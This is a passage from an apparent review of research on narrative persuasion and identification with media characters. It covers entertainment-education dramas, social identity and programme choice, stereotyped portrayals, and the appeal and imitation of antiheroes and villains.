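Identification could also work together with other processes. Igartua and colleagues proposed that identification leads to psychological insight, a sudden feeling of understanding something. In their experiment, viewers who reported more insight had more positive attitudes to immigrants, after controlling for identification, but did not allocate more money to an organisation that helps immigrants.

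### Drama made to change behaviour

Entertainment-education is the use of drama to change behaviour. The Mexican television producer Miguel Sabido developed a widely used form of it in the 1970s, drawing on Bandura's theory. These dramas typically have negative characters, who behave in ways the producers want to discourage, positive characters, who behave in ways they want to encourage, and transitional characters, who start with the undesirable attitude or behaviour and gradually change. In a serial about adult literacy, for example, a man might mock his neighbours for going to evening classes, a teacher might encourage everyone to enrol, and a factory worker might at first hide that she can't read but eventually join a class.

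In theory, the transitional character has an advantage. An adult who can't read has more in common with the factory worker than with the teacher, and can see how the worker gets from one position to the other. The child who struggled with fractions in the experiment by Schunk and colleagues had a similar role.

Igartua and colleagues found that such characters don't always appeal to the people they are meant for. Their films had a protagonist who expressed no opinion about immigrants, one who changed from a negative to a positive opinion, or one who supported immigrants throughout. The table shows the estimated identification scores:

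| Viewer's prejudice | No stated opinion | Changes opinion | Supportive throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.73 | 3.78 | 4.01 |
| Medium | 3.65 | 3.41 | 3.59 |
| High | 3.58 | 3.10 | 3.24 |

The most prejudiced viewers identified least with the protagonist who first shared their opinion and then gave it up. They may have seen the change as a betrayal, or as a sign that the film was trying to persuade them. A short film also gives viewers little time to grow attached to a character before the change, whereas a serial can take months. The result therefore may not apply to the long-running dramas for which Sabido designed his method.

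### Rwanda, Nigeria and Brazil

Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested one of these long dramas in Rwanda, about a decade after the 1994 genocide. The radio serial was about two fictional communities in conflict, and its makers wanted to reduce prejudice and violence. Paluck randomly assigned about a dozen communities to listen to either this serial or one about health. People listened in groups for a year.

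In her 2009 results, the reconciliation serial did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed what they thought other people considered normal, for instance about marriage between groups and speaking up when they disagreed. It also affected behaviour. At the end, the researchers gave each group a stereo and recordings of the serial to share, and the people who had heard the reconciliation serial were more willing to disagree openly about who should look after these items.

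Listeners seem to have acted differently because they thought the social norms around them had changed. These results don't fit a chain in which identification changes attitudes, which then change behaviour. Listeners may still have identified with the characters, and Paluck thought that both emotion and group discussion played a part. But people always listened in groups, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the drama from the effect of discussing it.

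In a study published in 2019, Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco-Olvera showed about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 in Nigeria either *MTV Shuga*, a drama about young people and HIV, or a series with no educational purpose. Eight months later, those who had seen *Shuga* were twice as likely as the others to get an HIV test. They also knew more about HIV, and fewer of the women had sexually transmitted infections.

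The researchers gave some viewers extra information about what other young people thought, and let some watch with friends, but neither made a significant difference. They concluded that the series worked mainly by informing viewers rather than by changing their ideas of what was normal, as the Rwandan serial had. The series had larger effects among viewers who said they were more involved in the story, which fits the theories of identification and transportation, although the researchers did not assign involvement.

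The makers of the soap operas that reduced fertility in Brazil mainly wanted to attract viewers, so the programmes were not entertainment-education. In their 2012 study, La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found evidence that people responded to the programmes themselves, not just to having a television. In areas that received the network, there was about a 33% chance that an area's 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's soap operas, compared with about 9% in areas that did not receive it.

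The effect on fertility was also stronger for women close in age to the heroines. This is one of the few pieces of evidence from outside the laboratory that actual similarity to a character affects what people do, but it doesn't show that these women identified more with the heroines. A woman of 38 who sees a heroine of about her age living well with one child or none can learn something about her own options without sharing the heroine's feelings. Similarity in age also made little or no difference to identification in most experiments, so identification is less likely to explain the result.

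### The average effect of a story

Studies as striking as these may not be typical. Sun, Li and Wang (2025), in *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion*, found 17 meta-analyses of narrative persuasion from 1997 to 2023. The later one by Rahmani and colleagues is the largest on film, television and radio, with 377 findings from 77 experiments and more than 24,000 people. In 63 of the experiments, researchers compared people who saw or heard a story with people who got no message or an unrelated one. In the other 14, they compared a story with a non-narrative message that contained the same information. The effects below are in standard deviations:

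| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Story against no message or an unrelated one** | | |
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Perceived norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |
| Laboratory experiments, all outcomes | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
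| Field experiments, all outcomes | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |
| **Story against a non-narrative message** | | |
| All outcomes | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Stories have a small to medium effect on average, and dramas made to persuade worked no better than ordinary entertainment. Stories had clear effects on attitudes and beliefs but no clear effect on perceived norms, which is the opposite of Paluck's result, though only eight studies measured norms. The effect in field experiments was about a third of the effect in laboratories, and could be zero. This may be because people in a laboratory have to watch the whole story and usually answer questions straight afterwards, whereas people at home can stop watching.

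The averages may be somewhat too high. When a study included no clear prediction about the direction of an effect, Rahmani and colleagues counted the effect as positive whichever way it went, which can only raise the average. But if researchers had been leaving disappointing results unpublished, smaller studies would probably have reported larger effects, and they did not.

These figures are the effects of whole stories, so they show little about how much identification contributes. Rahmani and colleagues excluded papers that reported only a mediation analysis, because they could not calculate the story's total effect from them. They found somewhat larger effects on prejudice than on other outcomes (p < 0.10), and suggested this was because stories help people take the perspective of other groups. But most studies of prejudice used existing entertainment, while most studies of health used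 purpose-made dramas, so the difference could have other causes.

The comparison with non-narrative messages is more relevant. A leaflet or lecture usually has no character to identify with, so if identification made stories especially persuasive, we would expect stories to do better. The estimated advantage of stories was 0.23, but the confidence interval is so wide that the true figure could be zero or more than twice as large. Oschatz and Marker, who included the printed stories that Rahmani and colleagues left out, found that stories had a greater effect than other messages on attitudes and intentions, and later on behaviour, though not on beliefs. Even a clear advantage would not establish that identification was the reason, since stories may also be easier to follow. Equal effects would not rule out a role for identification either, because a story's characters could make up for its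 less clear arguments.

Stories may have a larger advantage in attracting an audience. Rahmani and colleagues describe experiments in which people enjoyed a narrative film about cancer screening more than an informational one. But none of the experiments that compared stories with other messages let people choose whether to watch. Suppose Ruth's mother would never open a leaflet about children and risk but watches every episode of a series about Olga. The series has more chance to influence her, even if one episode is no more persuasive than the leaflet. Identification might then matter mainly because it keeps her watching.

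## Social identity: choosing media about one's own group and being influenced by it

A series about Olga, the climber, can influence Ruth's mother only if she chooses to watch it. People may choose a story partly because it is about a group they belong to, and their membership may also affect what they take from it. Media researchers explain both possibilities with two related theories from social psychology.

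### Two theories of group membership

Henri Tajfel defined social identity in 1978 as the part of a person's self-concept that comes from knowing they belong to a group, together with the "value and emotional significance attached to that membership". Two 19-year-olds can therefore have different age identities if one is proud to be young and the other hardly thinks about it.

According to social identity theory, which Tajfel developed with John Turner, people get some of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they look for comparisons that make their own group seem better than others. A teenager can find such a comparison in a comedy about clever teenagers and their clueless parents.

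Turner and others added self-categorisation theory in the 1980s. It holds that people sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of whichever group is salient. When a group is salient, they see themselves as more like its typical member and use what typical members do as a guide to how they should act. If Ruth's mother is a nurse, she may think of herself mainly as a parent at home, but a television drama about nurses in dispute with managers could make her think of herself as a nurse.

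The evidence that people favour their own group to protect their self-esteem is mixed. In one of the more supportive experiments, Nyla Branscombe and Daniel Wann (*Intergroup threat increases implicit stereotyping*, 1994) showed Americans a film of a boxing match in which an American either beat or lost to a Russian. Viewers who identified with America were more negative about Russians after the defeat than after the victory. Among those who saw the defeat, the viewers who were most negative about Russians later had the highest opinion of their own group.

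### Age and the choice of programmes

Harwood (1997), in *Viewing Age*, first tested whether people choose programmes about their own age group by looking at American television ratings. The table shows the ages of the lead characters in 12 fictional shows that were especially popular with one group of viewers:

| Viewers | Leads under 20 | Leads 20–59 | Leads 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 61% | 39% | 0% |
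| Adults aged 18–54 | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| Adults aged 65 or over | 13% | 69% | 19% |
| US population, for comparison | 29% | 55% | 17% |

Each age group watched more characters of its own age than the other groups did. But Harwood left out any show that was in more than one group's top ten, so the table exaggerates how much their tastes differed. Children may also watch shows about children because the plots are simpler or because networks advertise those shows to them.

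An experiment with 109 students dealt with these problems. The students read descriptions of 12 invented shows and rated how often they would watch each one. Each show had two versions with the same plot, one with young main characters and one with old ones, and each student read six of each. The students significantly preferred the young version of only four shows, though that is more than would be likely by chance. Age seemed to matter mainly in stories about romance. Harwood suggested that young people see romance as part of being young, so a love story about old people threatens their identity. But all the participants were young, and older people might also prefer to watch young couples.

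Harwood then looked at differences among young people in *Age Identity and Television Viewing Preferences* (1999). In this study, 202 students described their ideal television show without being told to mention characters. About a quarter included young characters or a college setting, and these students identified more strongly with their age group than the others did (3.74 against 3.44, d ≈ 0.4). All the students were young, so belonging to the group cannot by itself explain the difference. Age identity accounted for only about 3% of the variation in whether students mentioned young characters.

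Watching such shows may also strengthen the identity. Another of Harwood's papers, *Age identification, social identity gratifications, and television viewing* (1999), reports that young adults identified more with their age group after choosing shows with young characters. A small initial preference could therefore grow.

Knobloch-Westerwick and Hastall (2010), in *Please Your Self*, let younger and older German adults browse an online news magazine while software recorded what they read. The younger adults preferred stories about young people. The older adults did not show the same preference for their own age group, but they preferred negative stories about young people to positive ones. Those who read more of these negative stories had higher self-esteem afterwards. Social identity theory explains this better than a general liking for similar people does, because the older adults chose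 stories about people unlike themselves. But because they chose what to read, the stories may not have caused the difference in self-esteem.

### Ethnic groups as audiences

People can also protect a good opinion of their group by avoiding some programmes. In *Viewing and avoiding television among African Americans*, Abrams and Giles (2004, an early version of their 2007 article) surveyed Black viewers about choosing and avoiding programmes for reasons connected with their ethnic identity. They compared the answers with perceived group vitality, or how strong a group seems in status, numbers and institutional support. Viewers who more often chose programmes for identity reasons also saw Black Americans as a more vital group. The programmes may have given them this impression, or people who already had it may have been more interested in seeing their group on screen.

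Identity is probably a minor reason for most television viewing. In *Asian American television activity*, the viewers surveyed said they watched mainly for entertainment and to relieve boredom. Ethnic identity was an important reason only for those who identified strongly with their group.

Film producers have long worried that white audiences will avoid films with mostly Black casts. *The Role of Actors' Race in White Audiences' Selective Exposure to Movies* (Weaver, 2011) tested this with invented films whose casts varied in race. In the first experiment, 68 white students read about 12 romantic comedies and were less interested in those with mostly Black casts, whatever their attitudes to race (Pacific Standard, *Why Whites Avoid Movies With Black Actors*). A second experiment, with 79 white students and action films, found no overall effect of the cast's race, though students who were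 less inclined to say that race doesn't matter in society preferred mostly Black casts (BroadwayWorld, *IU Study Looks At Why Hollywood Blockbusters Often Lack Minority Characters*).

Group membership mattered most for romance, as it had in Harwood's experiment. Perhaps viewers like to imagine themselves in a love story, or prefer to watch couples they find attractive. Either could explain the result even if viewers don't want their group to compare favourably with another.

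Weaver and Frampton later found that white viewers' lower interest in films with minority actors was statistically explained by their belief that the films were meant for somebody else. In a second experiment, the drop in interest disappeared when white participants read positive comments about a film from other white people. The viewers were evidently responding partly to what they thought people like them watched, and had no fixed dislike of Black casts.

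*White Americans' preference for Black people in advertising has increased* (Lenk, Hartmann and Sattler, 2024) combined 62 American studies from 1956 to 2022, with 10,186 participants. Black viewers preferred adverts with Black models (d = 0.50), but white viewers' average preference for white models was close to zero (d = 0.08) and not statistically significant. White viewers preferred white models by 0.16 standard deviations in studies published before about 2000, but had almost no preference in later studies.

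The two figures should be similar if everyone simply preferred their own group. Lenk and colleagues point to distinctiveness theory, which holds that people are more aware of an attribute that is unusual in their surroundings. Being Black is less common in the United States than being white, so Black viewers should be aware of their race more often than white viewers. White viewers who identified less with their ethnic group, or were less prejudiced, had a stronger preference for Black models. These studies mostly measured reactions to a picture, which may not predict whether someone will watch a two-hour film.

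### How a character conveys a norm

Suppose Ruth's mother watches a hospital drama in which a nurse refuses to give a patient a drug because she thinks the doctor has made a mistake. Self-categorisation theory implies that if Ruth's mother is thinking of herself as a nurse and the character seems typical of nurses, she may conclude that nurses speak up about mistakes and become more willing to do so herself. She doesn't have to admire the character, or identify with her and so share her fear of the doctor.

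How the character's colleagues react also matters. The refusal looks normal if the other nurses nod, but if they stare at her in amazement, Ruth's mother may conclude that nurses usually keep quiet. A character can therefore belong to the viewer's group and still be a poor guide to its norms, like the uncle who knits in the earlier example about boys.

If the hospital sacks the nurse, Bandura's theory predicts that Ruth's mother will be less likely to copy her. But Ruth's mother might still think a good nurse ought to speak up, especially if the other nurses take the character's side. An experiment that varied both the punishment and the colleagues' reactions could separate the influence of norms from that of consequences.

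There is little direct evidence that fictional characters influence people in this way. The comments in Weaver and Frampton's experiment appeared to come from real viewers, and participants may simply have taken them as a sign that the film was good. In Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis, stories had no clear average effect on perceived norms. However, an average over whole audiences could miss the effect, because the theory predicts it mainly for viewers who belong to the character's group and are thinking about that membership.

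The theory also explains why how strongly people identify with a group should matter more than whether they belong to it. A nurse who took the job only to pay the rent has less reason to care what good nurses do. In 1996 Deborah Terry and Michael Hogg found this pattern in a study that didn't involve media. Students who thought their friends and peers at university exercised regularly were more likely to intend to exercise themselves, but only if they identified strongly with that group. A similar study of sun protection had the same result.

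People who identify strongly with a group may also differ in other ways. Committed nurses, for instance, probably have more friends who are nurses and already know what those friends would think. But researchers can remind a random subset of viewers of their group membership before a programme. If the example of a nurse in the programme influenced only the reminded nurses, existing friendships could not explain the difference.

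### When the portrayal is bad

People can't always choose how the media portray their group. In *Of Warrior Chiefs and Indian Princesses*, Fryberg, Markus and colleagues (2008) studied American Indian students' reactions to common images of their group. In the first of four studies, 48 high-school students saw a picture of Chief Wahoo, the cartoon mascot of the Cleveland Indians baseball team, saw a picture of Disney's Pocahontas, or read statistics about suicide, alcoholism and leaving school early. They then wrote the first five words that came to mind. About 80% of the words were positive after either picture, compared with 8% after the statistics.

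The next two studies used the same materials but measured how students felt about themselves and their communities. The questions about self-esteem concerned how they felt at that moment. The questions about community worth covered whether they respected people in their community and thought those people could improve things. The table shows how far each group's average was below that of students who saw none of the materials, in standard deviations:

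| Materials | Self-esteem (71 students) | Community worth (150 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Wahoo | 1.34 | 0.62 |
| Pocahontas | 1.23 | 0.62 |
| Statistics about social problems | 0.76 (not significant) | 0.44 (not significant) |

Pictures that the first group had associated with good things therefore seemed to make other students feel worse. Fryberg and colleagues think the pictures remind American Indians how narrowly other people see them. Only 6 of 1,488 characters in two weeks of prime-time television in 2002 were American Indian, so a few images have a lot of influence. Leavitt, Covarrubias and colleagues (2015) argue more generally that the media show white middle-class people in many roles but working-class people and ethnic minorities in only a few.

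The instructions could also explain these results. Before seeing either picture or the statistics, students read that most people know very little about American Indians beyond such portrayals. The comparison group read only that they would complete some questionnaires. Students may have found that statement about their own group depressing, whichever picture they then saw.

The fourth study avoided this problem. In it, 179 students at a mostly American Indian university described what they expected to be like in a year, and the researchers counted how many of their answers were about achievement, such as having a job or good grades. Beforehand, some students saw one of three mascots, some saw an advert for the American Indian College Fund that showed a young woman in front of microscopes, and some saw no picture. Students who had seen any of the mascots gave a smaller proportion of answers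 about achievement than those who had seen the advert (d between 0.37 and 0.54). Only one mascot, Chief Wahoo, had a clearly significant effect compared with seeing no picture.

In two other studies, Stephanie Fryberg and Daphna Oyserman found that images of American Indians raised the self-esteem of white students. Social identity theory would predict this if the images gave those students a flattering comparison. The finding also makes it less likely that mascots make everyone feel worse.

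### Absorbing, rejecting and keeping a distance

Members of a group might come to believe a bad portrayal of it, reject it as unfair, or try to distance themselves from the group. Schmader, Block and Lickel (2015), in *Social Identity Threat in Response to Stereotypic Film Portrayals*, found some evidence of the first reaction. They showed Mexican Americans and European Americans film clips with stereotyped Latino characters. The clips made Mexican Americans feel worse, whether or not the portrayal was realistic. In a second experiment, participants of both backgrounds felt more self-conscious when someone from their own group laughed openly at the stereotypes.

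Mexican Americans whose ethnicity was important to their identity reacted worse to the clips. They also had somewhat more negative implicit attitudes toward their own group, though they may not have consciously believed the stereotypes. Pride in one's group, in contrast, seemed to reduce the emotional harm. Strong group identification can therefore be linked to either more or less vulnerability to a negative portrayal, depending on whether it is measured as importance or pride.

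Emotions may affect whether people reject a portrayal of their group or distance themselves from the group. *Does Watching This Make Me Feel Ashamed or Angry* examined how Latino Americans responded to news coverage of immigration. Those who felt vicarious shame, though they had done nothing wrong themselves, tended to distance themselves from other Latinos and support stricter immigration policies. Those who felt angry tended to feel closer to other Latinos and oppose such policies. But people who already felt little connection with other Latinos might be more likely to react with shame, so the shame may not have caused the distance.

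In *The Effect of Prime Time Television Ethnic/Racial Stereotypes*, Tukachinsky, Mastro and Yarchi (2017) related portrayals in popular programmes over time to how Latino and Black Americans felt about ethnic groups, including their own. This national-level design can cover years of television, which short experiments can't, but it can't easily separate the effect of television from that of other changes in society. For example, a political campaign against immigrants could affect both what writers put in scripts and how Latinos answer surveys. The study also measured attitudes rather than behaviour.

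### Lower self-esteem is different from copying

A negative portrayal could harm members of a group without leading them to copy it. Fryberg and colleagues' studies gave students no opportunity to imitate Chief Wahoo, and having fewer thoughts about jobs and grades isn't imitation. Schmader and colleagues also didn't measure whether viewers acted like the characters in the clips.

Research on stereotype threat suggests that media can affect members of a group without showing them a behaviour to copy. According to this theory, people do worse at a task when they worry about confirming a negative stereotype of their group, because the worry takes up attention they need. In a 2002 study by Paul Davies and colleagues, women who had watched stereotyped television adverts did worse on a maths test than women who had watched other adverts. The adverts were not about maths, so they showed no one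 doing badly at it for the women to copy.

Appel and Weber (2017), in *Do mass mediated stereotypes harm members of negatively stereotyped groups?*, combined 33 such experiments. Stereotyped media lowered the performance or interest of people in the stereotyped group by 0.38 standard deviations on average. People outside the group did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (d = 0.17). Both groups should have done worse if viewers had simply been acting out what they saw, as in the earlier experiment where people did worse on a test after reading about a stupid hooligan.

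But the average is probably too high. Appel and Weber found signs that small experiments with disappointing results were missing, although the effect was still significant after a correction for this. In five of the seven experiments with at least 90 participants from the stereotyped group, the effect was between −0.02 and 0.14, which is close to zero or in the wrong direction. Other researchers have also failed to replicate stereotype threat in studies that didn't involve media.

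A film that lowers a viewer's self-esteem could even make them less likely to copy its characters. A student who feels ashamed of a drunken student in a film may drink less to be different. Another may enjoy the same film, feel proud of student life and drink more because that seems to be what students do. Researchers would have to measure both self-esteem and drinking to see that the film harmed both students.

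## Villains and morally ambiguous characters

A viewer who copies a drunken student in a film probably likes him, but people also enjoy watching characters they would never want to imitate. The best-known theory of how audiences come to like or dislike characters is affective disposition theory, which Dolf Zillmann and Joanne Cantor developed in the 1970s.

### Why people like characters who do wrong

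According to this theory, viewers continually judge whether a character is behaving well. They like the characters they approve of and hope things go well for them, and they dislike the others and hope they fail. According to the study *Disposition Development*, all versions of the theory hold that viewers prefer to see good characters rewarded and bad ones punished.

Grizzard, Francemone and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive experimental test of the affective disposition theory of drama*, tested the whole sequence with a story in three acts. They varied whether the character behaved morally in the first act and in the third, and whether the story ended well for the character. As predicted, readers liked the character more after moral behaviour and then hoped for a good outcome. But when readers liked the character, they also wanted the character to act immorally if that would improve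 the character's chances. The theory was better at predicting how much readers liked the ending than how much they enjoyed the whole story.

Antiheroes are a problem for the idea that viewers side with characters they judge to be moral. Walter White in the television series *Breaking Bad* is a chemistry teacher who makes illegal drugs and kills people, so viewers should dislike him and hope the police catch him, but many wanted him to get away. In *When Good Characters Do Bad Things* (2012), Maja Krakowiak and Mary Beth Oliver compared 313 people's responses to good, bad and morally ambiguous characters. People liked the ambiguous characters less than the good ones but enjoyed their stories just as much. They liked the bad characters least, yet found their stories equally absorbing and suspenseful. Suspense can apparently make up for a character people don't much like.

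This doesn't explain why viewers take Walter White's side. One explanation is moral disengagement, Bandura's term for the ways people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. They may say that it served a good cause, that somebody else was responsible, that nobody was really hurt or that the victim deserved it. Suppose that in a sequel Olga, the climber, steals food from another team's tent. Ruth may tell herself that Olga was starving and that the other team had plenty. In *The Role of Moral Disengagement*, Krakowiak and Tsay apply the idea to real people as well as fictional characters, since audiences also enjoy true stories about criminals.

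In *Expanding Disposition Theory* (2004), Arthur Raney suggested that viewers often like a character before they have any behaviour to judge. From the stories they have seen, they have built up schemas, or mental outlines, of how stories usually go. If a film opens with a charming thief planning a robbery, they recognise him as the hero of a heist film and take his side. They then excuse what he does because they want to go on liking him and enjoying the film. This reverses the order in the original theory, in which viewers like a character because they morally approve of his behaviour.

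Three studies in *Exploring How We Enjoy Antihero Narratives* support both explanations. People who had already seen one antihero story responded differently to similar ones, as would be expected if they had learned a schema. Cues that helped people excuse the character also affected their enjoyment, and moral judgement seemed to matter less than the original theory implies.

It is harder to establish whether viewers excuse an antihero before or after they come to like him. *Modeling the antihero narrative enjoyment process* reports a study in which 234 people watched one of three antihero films. The data fit a sequence in which people who were more willing to accept violence excused the character more, then identified with him and liked him more, and so enjoyed the film more. But viewers might have liked him first for other reasons, such as the actor's charm, and excused him afterwards,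 which would produce much the same correlations.

An antihero may also benefit from comparison with somebody worse. Walter White's rivals include drug dealers who seem even more ruthless than he is. In an interview with C-SPAM, Matthew Grizzard explains that people who like one character are already biased against a rival, and judge the rival's bad acts more harshly and their favourite's more leniently. A writer can therefore make a thief more appealing by giving him a vicious enemy, without changing anything the thief does. The character's own actions still matter. The four studies in *The Impact of Comparative Moral Superiority on Protagonist Appeal* (2024) found that the appeal of a sometimes immoral protagonist depended on the combination of good and bad things that person did, in real-world settings as well as in fiction.

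Viewers can also compare themselves with the character. Boston University's *Allure of the Antihero* describes a 2015 experiment in which Mina Tsay-Vogel and Krakowiak asked some people to write about acts they were proud of and others about acts they were ashamed of. Those who wrote about shameful acts enjoyed a story about a morally ambiguous character more than the others did. Perhaps they felt better about themselves beside someone who had done worse, in which case they enjoyed the story because they didn't want to be like the character.

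### Villains who resemble the viewer

People usually avoid comparing themselves with someone similar who has done something terrible. A man who learns that he shares a murderer's hobbies and sense of humour may be disturbed and worry about what others would think. Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker suspected that fiction removes this threat, so that people become interested in villains who resemble them.

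*Can Bad Be Good?* (2020) begins with data from CharacTour, a website where people take a personality quiz and become fans of fictional characters. According to the paper's abstract, the site had more than 232,000 registered users. Kellogg Insight's *When Do We Identify with the Bad Guy?* (2020), an account from the researchers' university, explains that the site rated characters on the same kinds of traits as its users. The more a hero had a trait, the larger the share of the hero's fans who had it too. The same was true of villains, although the researchers had expected people to avoid villains like themselves.

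However, the site also showed users which characters they most resembled and recommended stories to suit their personalities, so users may have become fans of similar villains partly because they came across them more often. Krause and Rucker's five experiments, with 1,685 people in total, avoid this problem.

In one of them, 100 students rated how uncomfortable various quizzes might make somebody. They gave an average of 4.92 out of 7 to a quiz about which real villain the person resembled, but only 3.81 to a quiz about fictional villains. In another, 397 people imagined getting a text message from a close friend recommending a film. For some of them, the message added that the villain, Sam, was uncannily like them. Half of the participants imagined watching the film alone. The other half imagined watching it on a first date, after reading a report that people who are alike in one way tend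 to be alike in others. The table shows how interested they were in seeing the film, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Setting | Friend just recommends the film | Friend also says the villain is like them |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.99 | 4.42 |
| First date, after reading the report | 3.40 | 2.77 |

Being like Sam made the film more attractive to people who would watch it alone and less attractive to people who would watch it on a first date. This fits the idea that fiction is normally a safe place to explore such a likeness. But a first date mainly makes people worry about what someone else will think of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they also find the comparison threatening in private.

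In 2021 Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues found that people who scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate others also reported sympathizing and identifying more with villains. Similarity may therefore affect which villains people are drawn to, although none of this research tested whether people copy them.

### Identifying with a villain without approving

People might seem more likely to copy a villain whose perspective they take than one they only want to watch. In *Engaging the Dark Side*, Frazer and Moyer-Gusé (2021) examined what happens when people identify with an antagonist, a character who opposes the main character's goals. Their story follows Jordan, a young candidate for Congress. His opponent, Peter, is grieving for a daughter who died in a drunk-driving accident and wants to change the law, but he has funded his campaign through insider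 trading. Half of the readers learned about the insider trading near the beginning of the story and half near the end.

Frazer and Moyer-Gusé expected a late reveal to increase identification with Peter, as it had increased experience-taking in Kaufman and Libby's studies of race and sexual orientation. The late reveal had no significant overall effect among the 140 readers they analysed. An effect appeared among the 42 men, but the researchers looked for a sex difference only after their prediction had failed. They had also excluded 33 people who did not name Peter as the antagonist, which could have distorted the comparison if readers who learned of his crime late were less likely to see him as an antagonist. Writing about their own past misdeeds beforehand also made no difference to how much readers identified with Peter, though it made people enjoy a story more in the 2015 experiment.

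Readers identified somewhat with Peter, though less than with Jordan (3.98 against 5.01 on a seven-point scale). The more they identified with Peter, the more inclined they became to say that they understood criminals, but they also became more supportive of longer sentences for economic crime. Frazer and Moyer-Gusé suggest that these readers felt guilt or shame on Peter's behalf and so thought he deserved punishment. The researchers did not assign how much each reader identified with Peter, so identification may not have caused either change. Still, the increased support for longer sentences is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who take a criminal's point of view come to approve of the crime.

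People who identify with antiheroes also tend to like them. In a 2019 article, Oliver, Bilandzic and Cohen, with four other researchers, reported two experiments in which the main character sometimes spoke directly to the audience. This made people feel that they were interacting with the character and were complicit in the character's actions. Those who felt this more strongly also identified more with the character, and those who identified more also generally liked the character more, however moral or immoral the character was. A villain who confides in the audience may thus seem like an accomplice. But liking a fictional accomplice has no real consequences for viewers, who might still refuse to do the same things themselves.

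### Copying a successful aggressor

Bandura, Ross and Ross showed in 1963 that children may also copy someone they disapprove of. In *Vicarious Reinforcement and Imitative Learning*, they divided 80 nursery-school children into four groups. Two groups each watched one version of a film in which a man called Johnny refuses to share his toys and another man, Rocky, attacks him. In one version, Rocky wins, helps himself to food and drink, and leaves with the toys in a sack. In the other, Johnny fights back and beats Rocky up. The third group watched the men play energetically without fighting, and the fourth saw no film.

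Children who had seen Rocky win copied his aggression more than those who had seen him lose, and were more likely to say they wanted to be like him. Yet they did not think he had behaved well, and many called him mean or wicked while pointing out that he got the toys. One child who had strongly disapproved of Rocky during the film later played much as Rocky had, and asked the experimenter for a sack like the one Rocky used to carry off the toys.

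Some children who chose to be like Rocky criticised Johnny, saying for instance that Rocky might have played nicely if Johnny had shared at the start. Adult viewers similarly excuse an antihero by blaming his victims. These children may have wanted to be like Rocky because he won, and looked for a justification afterwards. They were also very young, and an adult might find it harder to copy behaviour they had just condemned.

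The film contrasted victory with defeat, so it could not show whether Rocky's success encouraged children or his beating deterred them. Bandura's 1965 doll experiment, with 66 children, separated these possibilities by including a version in which nothing happened to the aggressive adult. In the other two versions, according to Texas Wesleyan University's textbook, a second adult either called the attacker a "strong champion" and handed over sweets and soft drinks, or called the attacker a "big bully" and spanked the attacker with a rolled-up magazine.

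Seeing the adult spanked reduced imitation, but children who saw the adult receive sweets imitated no more than those who saw no consequence. Young children presumably expect to be punished for hitting things and shouting. When an adult does both and nobody objects, they may conclude that hitting is allowed in this situation and need no further encouragement to imitate it.

Seeing a character spanked did not stop children from learning the character's actions, since nearly all of them could reproduce the actions once they were promised treats, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Imitating the Actions of Others*. A film that ends with a burglar in prison may likewise teach viewers how to pick a lock, and some might use the skill later if they expect to avoid prison.

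Punishment may also come too late in many stories for young children to connect it with the crime. In 1973 Andrew Collins showed children a television programme in which a character had bad motives for violence and suffered for it. For some of the children, advertisements separated the violence from the scenes that showed its motives and consequences. Eight- and nine-year-olds who saw this version afterwards chose more aggressive responses to imagined conflicts than others their age. The separation did not affect older children. A small child could therefore see a villain as successful if he prospers for an hour before his downfall, even if a teenager watching the same film would not.

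### Aggressive characters and aggression in adulthood

Bandura's experiments measured play within minutes of a film, while Rowell Huesmann and colleagues (2003) looked for much longer-lasting effects. In the late 1970s, they asked children in the Chicago area, aged six to ten, about the television they watched, how realistic they thought it was and how much they identified with aggressive characters. About 15 years later, they interviewed 329 of the same people and obtained archival records, such as criminal convictions, for 450.

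Children who had watched more violent television were more aggressive as adults. The correlation was 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women, so childhood viewing could account for about 4% of the variation in adult aggression. A correlation of 0.2 is roughly a d of 0.4, a small to medium effect. Childhood identification with aggressive characters also modestly predicted adult aggression. These relationships remained after the researchers adjusted for social class, intellectual ability and several aspects of parenting.

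One objection is that aggressive children choose violent programmes and see themselves in violent characters. The measure of identification makes this more plausible, because the researchers asked how much the children acted like particular characters, not whether they shared the characters' feelings or wanted to be like them. A boy who often fought would have good reason to say that he acted like a violent detective, even if television had never influenced him.

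Huesmann and colleagues considered whether aggressive children might choose to watch more violence. They found that childhood viewing predicted adult aggression even after they adjusted for childhood aggression, whereas childhood aggression was a poor predictor of watching violence as an adult. They concluded that television was more likely to have increased aggression than the reverse. But the second finding is not a good test of whether aggression affected what the children watched, because what aggressive seven-year-olds choose to watch may have little to do with what they watch at 22. Adjusting for childhood aggression helps more, though no measure of it is perfect. Classmates who rate a child's aggression, for example, don't see fights at home. Any aggression that the measure missed could still have influenced both the child's choice of characters and the adult's behaviour.

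*Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a 2003 review by Craig Anderson and colleagues, lists identification with aggressive characters among the factors that can alter the effect of violent media. Huesmann co-wrote the review, so it is not independent support for his study.

Many of the violent characters on American television in the 1970s were heroes. The detectives in *Starsky and Hutch* shot criminals, and audiences approved. Huesmann's study is therefore better evidence about violent heroes than about villains. The researchers worried more about a character like Dirty Harry, a film detective who wins glory by killing criminals, than about a despicable man who commits a bloodier murder and ends up in prison.

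### What makes a bad character influential

The strongest evidence is for the effect of going unpunished. It comes from the 1965 experiment, which changed only the ending of a film, and it requires no assumption about whether the children liked the adult. Unpunished violence is also common on screen. The National Television Violence Study, a large survey of American programmes in the mid-1990s, found that 73% of violent scenes showed no punishment for the violent character. Success probably matters too, since children wanted to be like Rocky when he won, but the 1965 experiment suggests that children may imitate a bad character who simply goes unpunished.

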